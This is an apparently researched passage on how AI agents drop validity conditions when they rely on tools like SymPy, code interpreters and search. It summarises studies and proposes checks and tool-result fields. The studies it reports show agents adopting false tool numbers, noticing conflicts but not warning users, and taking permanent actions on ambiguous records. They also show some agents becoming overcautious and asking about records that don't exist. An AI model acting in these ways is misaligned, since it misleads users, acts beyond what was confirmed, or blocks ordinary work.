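The grading could also hide a lost condition. A program uses SymPy to simplify the difference between the reference answer and the model's answer, and counts the answer as correct if the result is 0. Suppose the reference were (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) and the model answered x + 1. SymPy would cancel the common factor and return 0, so the program would accept the answer even though it omits the condition that x is not 1. Three language models review only the answers that the program rejects. The grading would usually mark an extraneous numerical solution as wrong, but would not record the cause.

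*Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (Ran, Ma and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for dropped validity conditions, but with ordinary Python instead of computer algebra. Its 436 problems come from atmospheric science textbooks, and the model has to write a function that calculates the answer. The paper reports that models often have learned the relevant formula or constraint but fail to keep applying it over several steps. Even strong models sometimes use a familiar method when the conditions in the question rule it out.

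GPT-5.5 with reasoning scored 97.6% on these textbook problems, which each have a single numerical answer, so lost constraints can explain wrong answers on at most 2.4% of them. This is a useful upper bound for one strong model on this type of question. Qwen-2.5-72B scored 41.1%, so its upper bound is 58.9%, which is too high to be informative.

Other tests cover the question, a written solution or the encoding of a problem, but not how the model interprets the result a tool returns. *Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (2026) uses questions that already show the invalid operation, such as the value of arcsin(2) in the real numbers. *Beyond the Answer Key* tests whether models can find the first invalid step in a written solution. *ASTOR* (2026) examines encodings and found that models dropped constraints about twice as often as they added them.

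The best evidence on how models treat returned results comes from experiments with code interpreters.

### Calculation in place of an argument

A tool often establishes a result only for the cases it has calculated. Snopov and Magai describe a run in which GPT-5.5 had to find a formula for a property of a family of knots. It used SageMath to calculate the cases p = 2 to 6, found p - 1 each time, and varied another parameter until larger calculations timed out. It then gave p - 1 as the general formula. The formula was right, but the calculations supported it only for small cases.

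Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, call this kind of habit *tool-induced myopia*, in which the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can calculate. They collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python helpful but not sufficient. They tested seven models on 1,000 of these, with and without a code interpreter, and kept the rest for training.

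One problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The numbers 1 to 6 work, for example, because 1 × 2 + 3 × 6 = 4 × 5. Gemini 2.5 Flash tried a few cases by hand, then wrote a program to test every pairing for each starting number n up to some limit. The program found solutions at n = 1, 2 and 6, and the model wrote that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

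The list is correct, but the program had checked it only up to the limit. The missing argument is short. The two products on the left add up to at least n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), while the product on the right is at most (n + 4)(n + 5). Subtracting the second expression from the first gives

n^2 - 3n - 18 = (n - 6)(n + 3).

The expression n^2 - 3n - 18 is positive for every n above 6, so no solution can start above 6, and a search from 1 to 6 completes the proof. The model had set this expression equal to zero while working on one of the cases by hand, but it didn't use the expression to limit the search.

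Fatahi Bayat and colleagues used one measure of accuracy and three of reasoning, which they applied only to solutions with correct final answers. The averages across the seven models were:

| Measure | Without the interpreter | With the interpreter |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final answers | 37.8% | 43.3% |
| Steps of the reference solution that were missing | 46.2% | 48.8% |
| Comparisons in which the judge preferred this version | 52.4% | 47.6% |
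| Score from a model trained to check individual steps | 76.7% | 71.1% |

The judge was GPT-5, which saw the two solutions in random order and scored them for errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic.

Two models differed from the averages. With the interpreter, o4-mini rose from 45.1% to 64.4% correct and Claude Opus 4 from 28.0% to 40.5%, by far the largest gains. They were also the only two models for which the judge more often preferred the solution written with the interpreter. So they didn't clearly reason worse with it, although they too left out slightly more of the reference steps.

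GPT-5 also classified the errors in each solution. With the interpreter, arithmetic errors became less common, while errors of logic, strategy and assumption increased for nearly every model. An assumption error is an unproved or false assumption that later steps depend on. Both dropping the condition x ≠ 1 and assuming that a pattern continues would count, so the increase in assumption errors doesn't show how often models lost a domain restriction.

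The reasoning gap generally widened as models made more tool calls. The calls may not have caused this, since harder problems probably lead to both more calls and weaker arguments.

To check whether the automatic measures had found real cases, two of the researchers read a sample of solutions written with the interpreter. They considered only solutions with a correct final answer that the judge had ranked below the version without the interpreter and in which the step-checking model had found an error. From these, they took the ten with the most missing steps for each model. They found tool-induced myopia in 38 of the 70 solutions (54.3%). Since these were the most suspicious cases, the rate among all solutions is probably much lower. The automatic measures were also wrong about nearly half of the cases they most strongly suggested.

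GPT-5 chose the problems, compared the solutions, listed the missing steps and classified the errors, and it was also one of the models under test. A bias toward written derivations over code would matter more than a bias toward its own writing, because each comparison is between two solutions by the same model. The grading instructions count an "unoriginal" strategy as an error, so GPT-5 may have penalised a search that was a complete proof. Counting missing steps also penalises valid proofs that use a different method from the reference.

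The other automatic steps have problems too. Two of the researchers checked a sample of 40 problems, and they both agreed with only 76.2% of GPT-5's decisions to include a problem. When neither model used the interpreter, the step-checking model scored GPT-4.1-mini at 93.0% and the much stronger GPT-5 at only 57.5%, probably because the step-checking model handles long solutions badly. The differences in reasoning are therefore less certain than the gain in accuracy. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

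### False numbers from a code interpreter

Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, tested what happens when a tool returns a wrong result. They falsified the output of a web search, a Python interpreter, and a second language model that summarised documents.

The interpreter test used 300 arithmetic problems, 50 each on addition, multiplication, division, remainders, logarithms and powers. Python ran the agent's code correctly, but another program then made the output wrong by multiplying every number in it by a factor. In the main test, the error was between 1% and 100%. If the correct result was 100 and the error was 20%, the agent would see 120, 83.333, -120 or -83.333.

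The factor stayed the same throughout a problem, so running the code again returned the same wrong number. But an agent could have discovered the fault by running a calculation whose answer it already knew. With a factor of 1.2, for example, 1 + 1 would return 2.4.

The *adoption rate* is the share of runs in which the agent gave a false value from the tool as its final answer. A high rate might only mean that the model couldn't do the calculation. The *override rate* therefore counts only problems that the model answered correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts.

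Across 14 models, the average adoption rate was 35.5% and the average override rate was 33.5%. These are some of the individual results:

| Model | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | 93.6% | 60.4% | 60.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 89.3% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 93.1% | 48.8% | 49.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.3% | 48.4% | 42.8% |
| Qwen3-235B-Think | 91.1% | 19.2% | 17.0% |
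| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.0% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Muse-Glimmer-30B | 93.0% | 4.9% | 4.7% |

GPT-5.4-nano and Muse-Glimmer-30B were about equally good at arithmetic without the tool, but one adopted the tool's false results at twelve times the rate of the other. Skill at arithmetic therefore can't explain why some models adopted so many of them.

Models were more likely to reject a result that looked wrong. They adopted 56.3% of false values with the correct sign, but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. They adopted 13.0% of false values for addition and 57.1% for logarithms, which are much harder to estimate without a calculator. When the error was larger than 100%, average adoption fell to 24.5%. This is a concern for dropped conditions, because a result such as x = 1 has nothing obviously wrong with its size or sign.

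How the model received the number made an even larger difference. Across six models, the adoption rate was 40.2% when the false number came from the code interpreter, 1.8% when the user supplied the same kind of false number, and 3.8% when it appeared under a heading marked as context. GPT-5.4-mini adopted 48.8% of the false numbers from the interpreter and none of those from the user.

In the web search test, models adopted false information at a rate of 75.4% when it came through the tool and 77.4% when the user supplied it, so they don't seem to trust tools more than people in general. A likely explanation for the difference from arithmetic is that models often redo a simple calculation when someone gives them the answer, but can't check a recent fact in the same way. The source of the number may not be the only cause, because the interpreter version of the arithmetic test also took several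 turns and its prompt included an instruction to use the tool.

When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false value from the interpreter, they mentioned a conflict in 87.9% and 96.0% of runs, respectively, and wrote the correct value in 73.0% and 64.2%, but they rarely warned the user. An agent may therefore notice a missing condition while reasoning and still leave it out of its answer.

Yang and colleagues also tried 871 arithmetic problems written as short stories, which are closer to what a user might ask. The average adoption rate for seven models was lower, at 21.5%, and ranged from 1.7% for Gemma-4-12B to 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. In tasks that needed both a fact and a calculation, six models adopted more than half of the false calculations on average. The researchers tested some stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, only with false search results. Those models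 adopted about half of the false search results, but this doesn't show how they would treat false numbers from code.

These experiments tested how models treat false numbers, not true results with missing conditions. Every arithmetic problem stayed within the domain of its operation, with no zero divisors or logarithms of negative numbers. A model could do well just by repeating the calculation and comparing the two numbers, but that check wouldn't reveal the lost condition in the running example. The 35.5% adoption rate is therefore not an estimate of how often models lose conditions.

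### Correct results that models ignore

Models also make the opposite mistake. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust Tools?*, studied open models of up to 32 billion parameters that had learned to use Python through reinforcement learning. One problem asks for the square of the smallest distance between the origin and the curve y = x^2/2 - 9. The squared distance is

x^2 + (x^2/2 - 9)^2,

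which is smallest when x^2 = 16, where it equals 17. The model's code returned 17, but its own reasoning had produced 18, and it answered 18.

Xu and colleagues used a language model to review more than 32,000 solutions. In 40% to 60% of the wrong ones, the solving model's reasoning contradicted the tool's result, and in more than half of these conflicts the model followed its own reasoning. They call a wrong answer "Tool Ignored" if the tool had returned the correct result. Such answers made up at least 15% of errors in every combination of four models and four sets of problems.

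These percentages are shares of wrong answers, not of all answers, so they can't be compared directly with the adoption rates for false numbers. They also depend on the reviewing model's judgement. Some models may have ignored the tool partly because of their instructions. The prompt for SimpleTIR, one family of models in the study, includes the words "you can choose to believe or not believe it" about the tool's result.

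Telling an agent to distrust every result would make such errors more common and lose much of the benefit of delegation. The six models Yang and colleagues compared answered about 86% of the arithmetic problems correctly without a tool, and 99.8% when the interpreter returned correct results. In the SageMath experiment, only four of the 133 problems were solved by a model without tools but by no model with them.

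Xu and colleagues tried to let the model's confidence decide when it should trust the tool. Their software takes the highest probability that the model assigned at each position in its code, p1 to pn, and calculates

(p1 × p2 × ... × pn)^(1/n).

If this value is at least 0.96, the software adds a sentence telling the model to believe the result. Otherwise, it adds one telling the model to reconsider its code or reasoning. This raised average accuracy on five sets of mathematics problems by between 4.1 and 7.5 percentage points, depending on the model.

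Accuracy fell significantly when the threshold was so low that the model always trusted the tool. It also fell when the threshold was so high that the model always received the instruction to reconsider.

A method that measures a model's confidence in its code, rather than whether the code represents the user's problem, would probably not detect a lost condition. A model would probably write a short, ordinary command such as `solve(Eq(x + 1, 2), x)` with high confidence, and the software would then prompt it to accept x = 1.

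The agent can trust SymPy's solution to x + 1 = 2, but it needs to check whether the equation still represents the user's question. General distrust of the tool wouldn't help, because a model that solves the equation by hand will get x = 1 again and may become more confident in the wrong answer.

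## How an agent should tell the user about conditions

An agent that notices a missing condition helps the user only if it mentions the condition in its answer, and agents often omit such caveats. Yang and colleagues checked what agents told users after adopting a false result from a web search or a code interpreter. Only 4.2% of the answers warned that the result might be wrong. Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote two thirds of the warnings, all of them in the web search test, and without that model the rate was 1.5%. In the code interpreter test, 119 of 7,520 answers (1.6%) included a warning.

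The two Qwen reasoning models usually noticed a conflict when they adopted a false number from the interpreter, although some of these conflicts concerned only rounding or formatting. But Qwen3-30B-Think warned the user in none of 355 answers, and Qwen3-235B-Think in 12 of 173. The prompt may have discouraged warnings, since it required each answer to end with a line containing only a number.

Making an agent reason more may not solve this. In *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026), four models handled customer-service requests with and without a required thinking step. On retail tasks, all four succeeded less often with the step, and GPT-5's success rate fell from 74.8% to 69.6%. On airline tasks, GPT-4.1 improved and the other three got worse. These figures measure completed tasks rather than warnings, so they are only indirect evidence.

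*AgentHabit* (2026), which compares how models behave on everyday tasks, found that GPT and Claude models, except the smaller versions, tend to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google models often fill in missing information without asking the user or stating what they assumed.

### When an agent may act on a claim

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, propose a standard for agents that change records on a user's behalf. Suppose a user asks an agent to cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva. The request takes for granted that only one reservation fits that description. The agent may act only if every such claim reaches one of three states before the user loses the chance to object:

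- *Settled*: what the agent has observed shows that the claim is true. For example, a full search returns only one reservation.
- *Resolved*: the agent has asked, and the user has confirmed the claim or told the agent to go ahead anyway.
- *Disclosed*: the agent has told the user about the doubt while the action can still be undone.

Let σ be the set of possible situations that fit what the agent has observed, and let φ be the set of situations in which the claim is true. The claim is settled if σ lies entirely inside φ, refuted if the two sets don't overlap, and open otherwise.

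The same test works for validity conditions. If a user says that x is a length, σ contains the positive numbers:

| Condition | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| x is not 0 | settled | no positive number is 0 |
| x is not 1 | open | a length may or may not be 1 |
| x is negative | refuted | no positive number is negative |

The agent can leave out "x is not 0", but it should ask about or state "x is not 1". It can't use a result that requires x to be negative.

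Zhao and colleagues tested database records, not mathematics, so applying their standard to calculations is an inference. Calculations are easier in one respect, because a user who reads a formula and its condition can still decide not to use the formula, while a cancelled flight may be impossible to restore.

### A procedure for calculations

Suppose someone starting a business asks for a formula for the number of units they must sell to cover their fixed costs. Call the fixed costs F, the price p and the cost of making each unit c. The agent asks a computer algebra system to solve pn = F + cn for n, and gets

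n = F/(p - c).

The agent could then apply the standard in four steps:

1. **Collect the conditions.** The formula divides by p - c, so p and c must differ. A number of units can't be negative, so p must be greater than c. It must also be a whole number. Finally, the equation assumes that p and c stay the same however many units the business sells.
2. **Discharge what it can.** If p is greater than c, the two can't be equal, so the agent can drop the weaker condition. Rounding up takes care of whole numbers. If the user has said that the price is £12 and the unit cost is £8, the agent can also discharge p > c.
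3. **Ask about anything that would change the method.** If the user has mentioned discounts for large orders, the price depends on n and the agent needs a different equation.
4. **State the rest beside the result.** If p and c remain symbols, the answer should include the condition that p is greater than c.

Zhao and colleagues' standard requires an agent to look into a possible problem or ask about it, however unlikely it is, unless the agent can disclose the doubt in time. An agent doing a calculation can usually state a condition in a clause, so it can save its questions for cases where one answer can't cover both possibilities well. In the running example, the agent should ask when the request leaves unclear whether the user means the slope between two points or the slope of the curve at one point.

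A question to the user is useful only if the reply can resolve the agent's uncertainty. In one of their retail tests, Zhao and colleagues recorded 14 cases in which two of the newest models questioned which account was right and then changed one anyway. Ten of these changes came after a reply that couldn't distinguish the customers, and none came after a reply that could. It is therefore better to ask "Is your price always higher than your unit cost?" than "Are the usual assumptions acceptable?"

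If the agent uses the result itself, for example to order stock based on the break-even formula, it must mention the condition before it acts. In one test with a permanent cancellation, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it acted, but only after the cancellation had gone through.

Zhao and colleagues gave 13 older models an undo tool, but this didn't solve the problem either. Some models acted more often. Twelve acted after seeing a count of two records, and 11 of those told the user about the other match in at most half of the runs where they did so.

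### How the tool presents the condition

An agent is more likely to deal with a condition if the tool makes it visible. Zhao and colleagues tested this by changing what a search returned but not the user's request. They used 16 requests, each for a permanent action on one named record, and ran each request five times for every kind of search result. When two records matched, an agent failed if it acted without asking.

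The percentages show how often agents acted:

| What the search returned | Earlier agents | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only matching record | 80% | 100% | 96% | 98% |
| The first of two matches, with no sign of the other | 79% | 100% | 93% | 96% |
| The first of two, with the limit stated in the tool's description | 84% | 38% | 81% | 68% |
| The first of two, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3% | 14% | 9% |
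| The first of two, with a count of two | 54% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Both matches | 20% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The figures for earlier agents are averages over 36 models, or 35 for the note. Those models mostly ignored the tool description and the note, and often acted even when shown the count. Several mentioned the count in their reasoning before acting, much as the Qwen models identified false numbers and then repeated them. The newest models opened the second record whenever the search count included it.

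The note made the newest models cautious whether or not it applied. When only one record matched and the search still returned the note, they acted in just 4% to 13% of runs, because they were asking about a second record that didn't exist. The match count avoided this by letting them act when there was one match and ask when there were two.

A symbolic tool could present a condition in similar ways. For the integral of x^n, the options might look like this:

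| Where the condition appears | Example | Closest search test |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's documentation | "Results hold for almost all parameter values" | limit in the description |
| A general remark in the result | "x^(n+1)/(n+1); special cases may exist" | note |
| A separate branch for each case | "x^(n+1)/(n+1) if n is not -1; ln x if n is -1" | both matches listed |

The search results suggest that a condition is easiest to miss when it is in the documentation, and that a general remark may lead newer models to add unnecessary caveats or questions. Separate branches, as in SymPy's piecewise results for this integral, give the exceptional case and its answer. They are probably the safest choice when there are only a few cases.

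The comparison is limited because two matching records show that the user's description is ambiguous, whereas a branch for n = -1 doesn't show whether n is ever -1. A full listing also didn't always help more than a count. In another test, the user asked an agent to delete a folder and said it was empty, but it contained one item. Twenty-seven earlier agents went ahead in 28% of runs when the tool counted the item and 29% when it listed the item. When the user didn't say the folder was empty, the agents went ahead in about two thirds of runs with either format. Agents may therefore check a condition more carefully when the user states it than when the user only implies it.

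Clear wording can help a reviewer more than it helps the agent. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a search tool that reported "Found 20 document(s)" when 4,772 documents matched, because it could return only 20. In one experiment, three verifier models each judged 30 unsupported answers. Changing only the wording of the tool results turned all 90 verdicts from acceptance to rejection. But agents still confused document numbers with scan numbers after the researchers added labels naming the numbering system.

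A general reliability label is a weaker signal than a specific condition. Yang and colleagues attached such labels to false search results and told six models to take them into account. The models adopted 70.3% of the false results labelled "low", 74.9% of those labelled "high" and 75.4% of those with no label. Without the instruction, the labels had no clear effect. The researchers didn't test labels on code output, but an agent couldn't learn from a "low reliability" label that it should check a case such as x = 1.

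### When the tool hides the condition

If a tool gives no sign of a condition, telling the agent to be careful may not help. Zhao and colleagues prove this for searches. If everything the agent can read is the same whether one record matches or two, the agent must act equally often in both cases before it asks a question. An instruction to be careful can make the agent act less often, but by the same amount in both cases.

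An agent that uses a computer algebra system is usually in a better position because it still has the user's original problem. If SymPy simplifies (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) to x + 1, the agent can check the original expression and see that x can't be 1. Conditions that arise within the system's own calculation, such as the values of α, λ and σ for which a long integral formula fails, are much harder to reconstruct, so the tool needs to return them with the result.

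Many agents connect to tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for the messages that pass between them. Zhao and colleagues point out that an MCP tool result has no field to mark it as partial. They cite the June 2025 version, but this is still true of the July 2026 version. GenMCP, a software library generated from the official definitions, lists five fields for a tool result:

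| Field | Purpose |
|---|---|
| `content` | text, images and other material for the model |
| `structuredContent` | data in a structure that a program can read |
| `isError` | whether the tool failed |
| `resultType` | whether the request is complete or needs more input |
| `_meta` | additional information about the message |

The word "complete" is easy to misread. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) defines it to mean that the request succeeded and the result contains the final content. A search that returns 20 of 4,772 documents can therefore be "complete", and so can a simplification that has dropped the condition x ≠ 1.

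Developers can add the missing field themselves. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a tool can publish an output schema, which describes the structure of its results, and the server must then follow it. A simplification tool could return:

```
"structuredContent": {
  "result": "x + 1",
  "conditions": ["x != 1"]
}
```

Even if the schema requires a `conditions` field, the wrapper can return an empty list. That might mean that there are no conditions or that the wrapper didn't check for any, so a further field could list the checks it ran. With SymPy, the wrapper would have to look for cancelled factors itself, for example by comparing the denominators in the model's original text with those in the result.

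The protocol also recommends that a tool repeat its structured data as ordinary text. The condition can then reach a model even if the software connecting the model to the tool passes on only the text.

Developers don't always use the options they have. Zhao and colleagues had a language model review the code of 418 search tools. Among the tools for MCP servers and agent toolkits that limited their results, about two in five gave no sign that more records might exist. One of these, a wrapper for the payment company Stripe, discarded the field that Stripe provides to signal this. A wrapper that passes on SymPy's formula without its conditions makes the same kind of mistake.

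An MCP tool can also request information from the user before it returns a result. It sends the result type `input_required` with a short form for the user to fill in, and the software repeats the call with the user's answers. An integration tool could use this to find out whether n can be -1.

One experiment gives some support for building the question into the tool. Zhao and colleagues added a second customer with the same name and postcode to a set of retail tasks. The original search tool returned only the first match. When that was the wrong customer, 13 earlier agents changed the wrong account in about a quarter of conversations. The researchers then made the tool withhold every account until the user supplied a matching street address. When the simulated user knew the address and answered truthfully, no agent could change the wrong account, and the agents completed 66.5% of tasks,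 compared with 66.0% when only one customer matched.

### Prompts that ask for checks or warnings

Yang and colleagues tested whether extra instructions would make models less likely to adopt false results. For the code interpreter, they tried three instructions on six models:

| Instruction | What the model should do | False numbers adopted | Accuracy with correct output |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | | 40.2% | 99.8% |
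| COMPARE | compare the output with its own knowledge, the task and any result it can work out | 31.2% | 100.0% |
| VERIFY | if it finds a conflict, check the result by a different method | 30.4% | 99.9% |
| DISCLOSE | if the evidence conflicts, give both values and explain which one it uses | 38.6% | 99.9% |

COMPARE and VERIFY reduced the adoption of false numbers on average, but their effects varied by model. COMPARE cut GPT-5.4-mini's adoption rate from 48.8% to 23.7%, and VERIFY cut GPT-5.4-nano's from 60.4% to 31.3%. Neither helped Gemma-4-31B or Muse-Glimmer-30B, which had adopted fewer false numbers to begin with. The small improvement under DISCLOSE was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

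Yang and colleagues report only adoption and accuracy for DISCLOSE, so it's unknown whether it produced more warnings. Adoption is a poor measure of this instruction. An agent could show the user both numbers, explain the conflict and then choose the false one. The grader would count that answer as adoption, even though the user would be much better off than with no warning.

These instructions would probably work less well for lost conditions. VERIFY and DISCLOSE apply only once the model has found a conflict, and x = 1 doesn't conflict with x + 1 = 2. COMPARE is more promising because it directs the model to the task's constraints, which could lead it back to the original fraction. A more direct instruction would be to test every solution in the user's original equation and list anything the result requires that the user hasn't guaranteed. Yang and colleagues didn't test such an instruction.

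### The risk of too many caveats

If an agent attaches every possible condition to every answer, the user may stop reading the conditions. This objection is reasonable, but the evidence for it is indirect.

Zhao and colleagues added an instruction to ask the user whenever a description fitted more than one record or a record contradicted the user. When the search counted a second match, earlier agents acted 9% of the time with this instruction, down from 54%. Some of that drop comes from agents that became too cautious. Seven of the 36 agents kept acting when there was one match and usually stopped when there were two, but 16 acted in at most a quarter of runs even when only one record matched. An instruction to "mention all assumptions" could similarly lead some models to add caveats to answers that don't need any.

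General distrust can also make answers worse. In the web search test, COMPARE reduced Qwen3-30B's accuracy from 90.7% to 71.5% when the search results were correct.

There is less evidence about how readers respond to stated conditions. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) asked people to review an agent's work with its assumptions listed. Some thought the list was sufficient, while others wanted more detail. Two worried that something was missing when the agent listed few or no assumptions, and three disagreed with assumptions the agent had made. These participants had a use for stated assumptions, but they were few, and the study didn't test whether readers miss an important item in a long list. *AgentHabit* notes that some users may prefer a concise answer.

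The procedure already removes many unnecessary caveats, because an agent needn't mention a condition it has discharged. For the rest, a sensible rule is to state a condition if it could fail for values the user might try and if its failure would change what the user should do. In the break-even example, the agent should therefore state p > c, but it needn't say that all the variables are real numbers, because prices and costs always are.

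### A bad answer and a good one

Here is a poor answer to the request for a break-even formula:

> n = F/(p - c), assuming that all variables are real, the denominator is nonzero and standard conditions apply.

An agent that gives a user the break-even formula, fixed costs / (price − unit cost), should say that it applies only when the price is higher than the unit cost. Saying that the denominator must be nonzero is not enough. If fixed costs are £2,000, the price is £8 and each unit costs £9 to make, the denominator is -1, which meets that condition, but the formula gives -2,000 units. The phrase "standard conditions" doesn't help either, because it gives the user nothing to check.

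A better answer would be:

> If your price p is higher than your unit cost c, you need to sell F/(p - c) units, rounded up, to cover your fixed costs F. If it isn't, you won't cover them no matter how many you sell. This assumes that p and c don't change with the number of units.

The main condition comes in the same sentence as the formula, so a user who copies that sentence keeps both. The answer describes the condition in terms of prices and costs, which the user knows, and explains what happens if the condition doesn't hold. The assumption about constant prices comes last because it matters only to some businesses.

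If the user wants the formula for a spreadsheet, the agent should build the condition into the cell. With fixed costs in A2, the price in B2 and the unit cost in C2, it could write:

```
=IF(B2>C2, ROUNDUP(A2/(B2-C2), 0), "Price must exceed unit cost")
```

The check then still works when someone who hasn't seen the agent's explanation copies the cell to another row or changes the price months later.

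## How to test for lost conditions

An agent must find a condition before it can tell the user about it. With an equation, the simplest way to find one is to substitute the answer back into the original equation.

### Two checks for an equation

The equation √(x - 1) = x - 3 shows why this is necessary. Squaring both sides gives x - 1 = x^2 - 6x + 9, which rearranges to

x^2 - 7x + 10 = (x - 2)(x - 5) = 0.

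The roots are 2 and 5. At x = 5, both sides of the original equation equal 2. At x = 2, the left side is 1 and the right side is -1, so only 5 is a solution.

The extra root appears because 1 and -1 have the same square. The squared equation therefore also has the solution of -√(x - 1) = x - 3, which is 2. In the terms of *Beyond the Answer Key*, squaring is a candidate-generating step, so it leaves an obligation to check each candidate. Adding 3 to both sides preserves equivalence and leaves no obligation, because subtracting 3 restores the original equation.

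A solver can also exclude false roots by keeping a condition with the squared equation. In √(x - 1) = x - 3, the square root is never negative, so x - 3 must be at least 0. The equation x - 1 = (x - 3)^2 with the condition x ≥ 3 has exactly the same solutions as the original, and the condition rules out 2 without substitution. This is often easier when the equation contains other symbols. For √x = x - a, the roots of the squared equation are awkward expressions in a, but the condition is just x ≥ a.

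Substituting solutions into the original equation catches extra roots but not lost ones. For example, dividing x^2 = 3x by x gives x = 3, which satisfies the original equation. But the division is valid only when x is not 0, and 0 is also a solution. Checking 3 won't reveal that 0 is missing. An agent that divides by an expression should therefore find where the expression equals 0 and test those values in the original equation.

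An agent can also look for lost roots without retracing its steps, by asking an SMT solver for a value that solves the original equation but isn't on the list of answers. The two checks catch opposite errors:

| Claimed solutions | Substitute each one into the original | Search for a solution not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| √(x - 1) = x - 3: 2 and 5 | fails at 2 | finds nothing |
| x^2 = 3x: 3 | passes | finds 0 |
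| (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) = 2: 1 | fails, because 0/0 is undefined | finds nothing |

The agent should do the substitution in ordinary arithmetic, since an SMT solver could accept x = 1 by giving 0/0 the value 2.

A test for missing conditions in a formula has to include the exceptional values deliberately, because substituting random numbers is a poor way to find them. The formula x + 1 agrees with (x^2 - 1)/(x - 1) at every number except 1, so a random test will almost certainly miss the exception.

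### Language models as checkers

Instead of running these checks, a developer might ask a second model to check the working. *Beyond the Answer Key* tested three small open models for this. Each model received a worked solution to an equation of the form ax + b = cx + d, with whole-number coefficients from -10 to 10. Its task was to determine whether the final answer was correct, whether all the working was valid, and which step contained the first error, if any.

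Half of the solutions followed the usual route, and the rest took a detour, such as doubling both sides of 4x + 7 = 2x - 5 before collecting terms. Four of the six kinds of detour preserve equivalence: adding a term to both sides, moving terms to the right, and multiplying or dividing by a nonzero constant. The other two, squaring both sides and multiplying by an expression that contains x, can introduce extra roots, so the valid solutions that use them include a check of each candidate in the original equation.

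There were 1,080 solutions of each type, usual and unusual. A third were valid throughout, a third had an error that led to a wrong answer, and a third had an invalid step but still ended with the right answer. That last group matters most here, because a solution that loses a condition can also end with the right answer. The models judged the working invalid in these proportions:

| Model | Valid, usual route | Valid, with a detour | Invalid step but right answer, with a detour |
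|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.7% | 75.6% | 72.0% |
| Qwen3-14B | 6.1% | 83.9% | 73.9% |
| Phi-4-Reasoning | 7.8% | 85.3% | 84.2% |

All three models rejected valid unusual solutions more often than unusual solutions that reached the right answer through an invalid step. Their high scores for catching such steps therefore show little ability to tell valid solutions from invalid ones. When the answer was also wrong, only Phi-4-Reasoning rejected invalid solutions more often (91.4%) than valid ones. In these wrong-answer solutions, the models located the first wrong step only 18% to 23% of the time.

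Qwen3-14B accepted the final answer in 90% of the valid detour solutions, so it could usually do the arithmetic. It seems to have treated an unfamiliar step as a mistake. Taking a majority vote over seven attempts didn't help. For GPT-OSS 20B, voting cut accuracy in judging unusual working from 54% to 31%, because the attempts mostly repeated the same error.

The published results combine all six detours, so they don't show whether the models treated squaring followed by a check differently from harmless doubling. The invalid solutions contain planted errors in arithmetic or algebra, and the results don't include a separate rate for noticing a skipped candidate check. Stronger models may also do much better on equations this simple. Still, a reviewing model that distrusts unfamiliar steps could lead an agent to remove a valid check. The benchmark's labels come from a program that uses exact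 arithmetic, and an agent can use such a program too whenever the problem allows it.

### Checking each step with SymPy and Z3

*Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (Zhou and Zhang, 2025) describes MATH-VF, a system that checks written solutions to math problems. One language model translates a solution into a simple formal language, labeling each statement as, for example, a given fact, an assumption or a conclusion, and recording which earlier statements each conclusion depends on. A second model then checks whether each conclusion follows from those statements, using SymPy for algebra and Z3 for logic.

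If the translation carries a premise such as x ≥ 3 forward, every later step can use it. Omitting a premise usually causes a false alarm because the conclusion becomes harder to prove. Inventing a premise is more dangerous because it can make a faulty step pass.

This kind of check tests only whether each line follows from earlier ones. The equation √(x - 1) = x - 3 implies that x is 2 or 5, so every line of the working could pass even though the answer "2 and 5" is wrong. To catch the extra root, the translation must also include the claim that 2 solves the original equation, which Z3 or SymPy can refute.

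Zhou and Zhang used DeepSeek-V3 for both jobs and tested the system on four models' solutions to MATH500, a set of competition problems. The system scored between 92.4% and 95.7% at judging whether a solution contained errors, compared with 87.9% to 90.6% for a model without tools.

These scores may be a poor measure of how many errors the system catches. Another method, which translated the solutions for the proof assistant Coq (now Rocq), scored only 3.9% on solutions from a model that got about 20% of its answers wrong. A checker that rejects almost everything should at least be right about those wrong answers, so the score seems to count mainly whether a method accepts correct solutions. On ProcessBench, whose score covers both finding errors and accepting correct work, MATH-VF averaged 74.1, while a model trained specifically for checking averaged 78.3.

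An example in the paper shows how an error introduced between two tools can defeat the check. The system has to decide whether f(x) < 0 implies x^2 < y. f(x) is a sum of six terms that factors as (3^x + 1)(x^2 - y - 1), but the example gives the last factor as x^2 - y + 1. Z3 correctly confirms that x^2 - y + 1 < 0 implies x^2 < y, so the system accepts the original claim, which is false. If x and y are both 0, f(x) is -2, but x^2 is not less than y. The wrong sign may be a misprint in the paper, but Z3 could not have caught it because it never received the original formula.

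### Changing a limit to see whether the answer moves

Substitution is less useful for optimisation because a solver's plan always satisfies the constraints in the program, so the check can't reveal a missing one. An agent can instead change one of the user's numbers and solve again. If a limit affects the plan, tightening it should change the result.

Suppose a potter earns £5 on each jug and £4 on each bowl. The kiln holds 10 pieces, a customer has ordered 2 jugs, and there are enough handles for 6. With x jugs and y bowls, the task is to maximise 5x + 4y subject to

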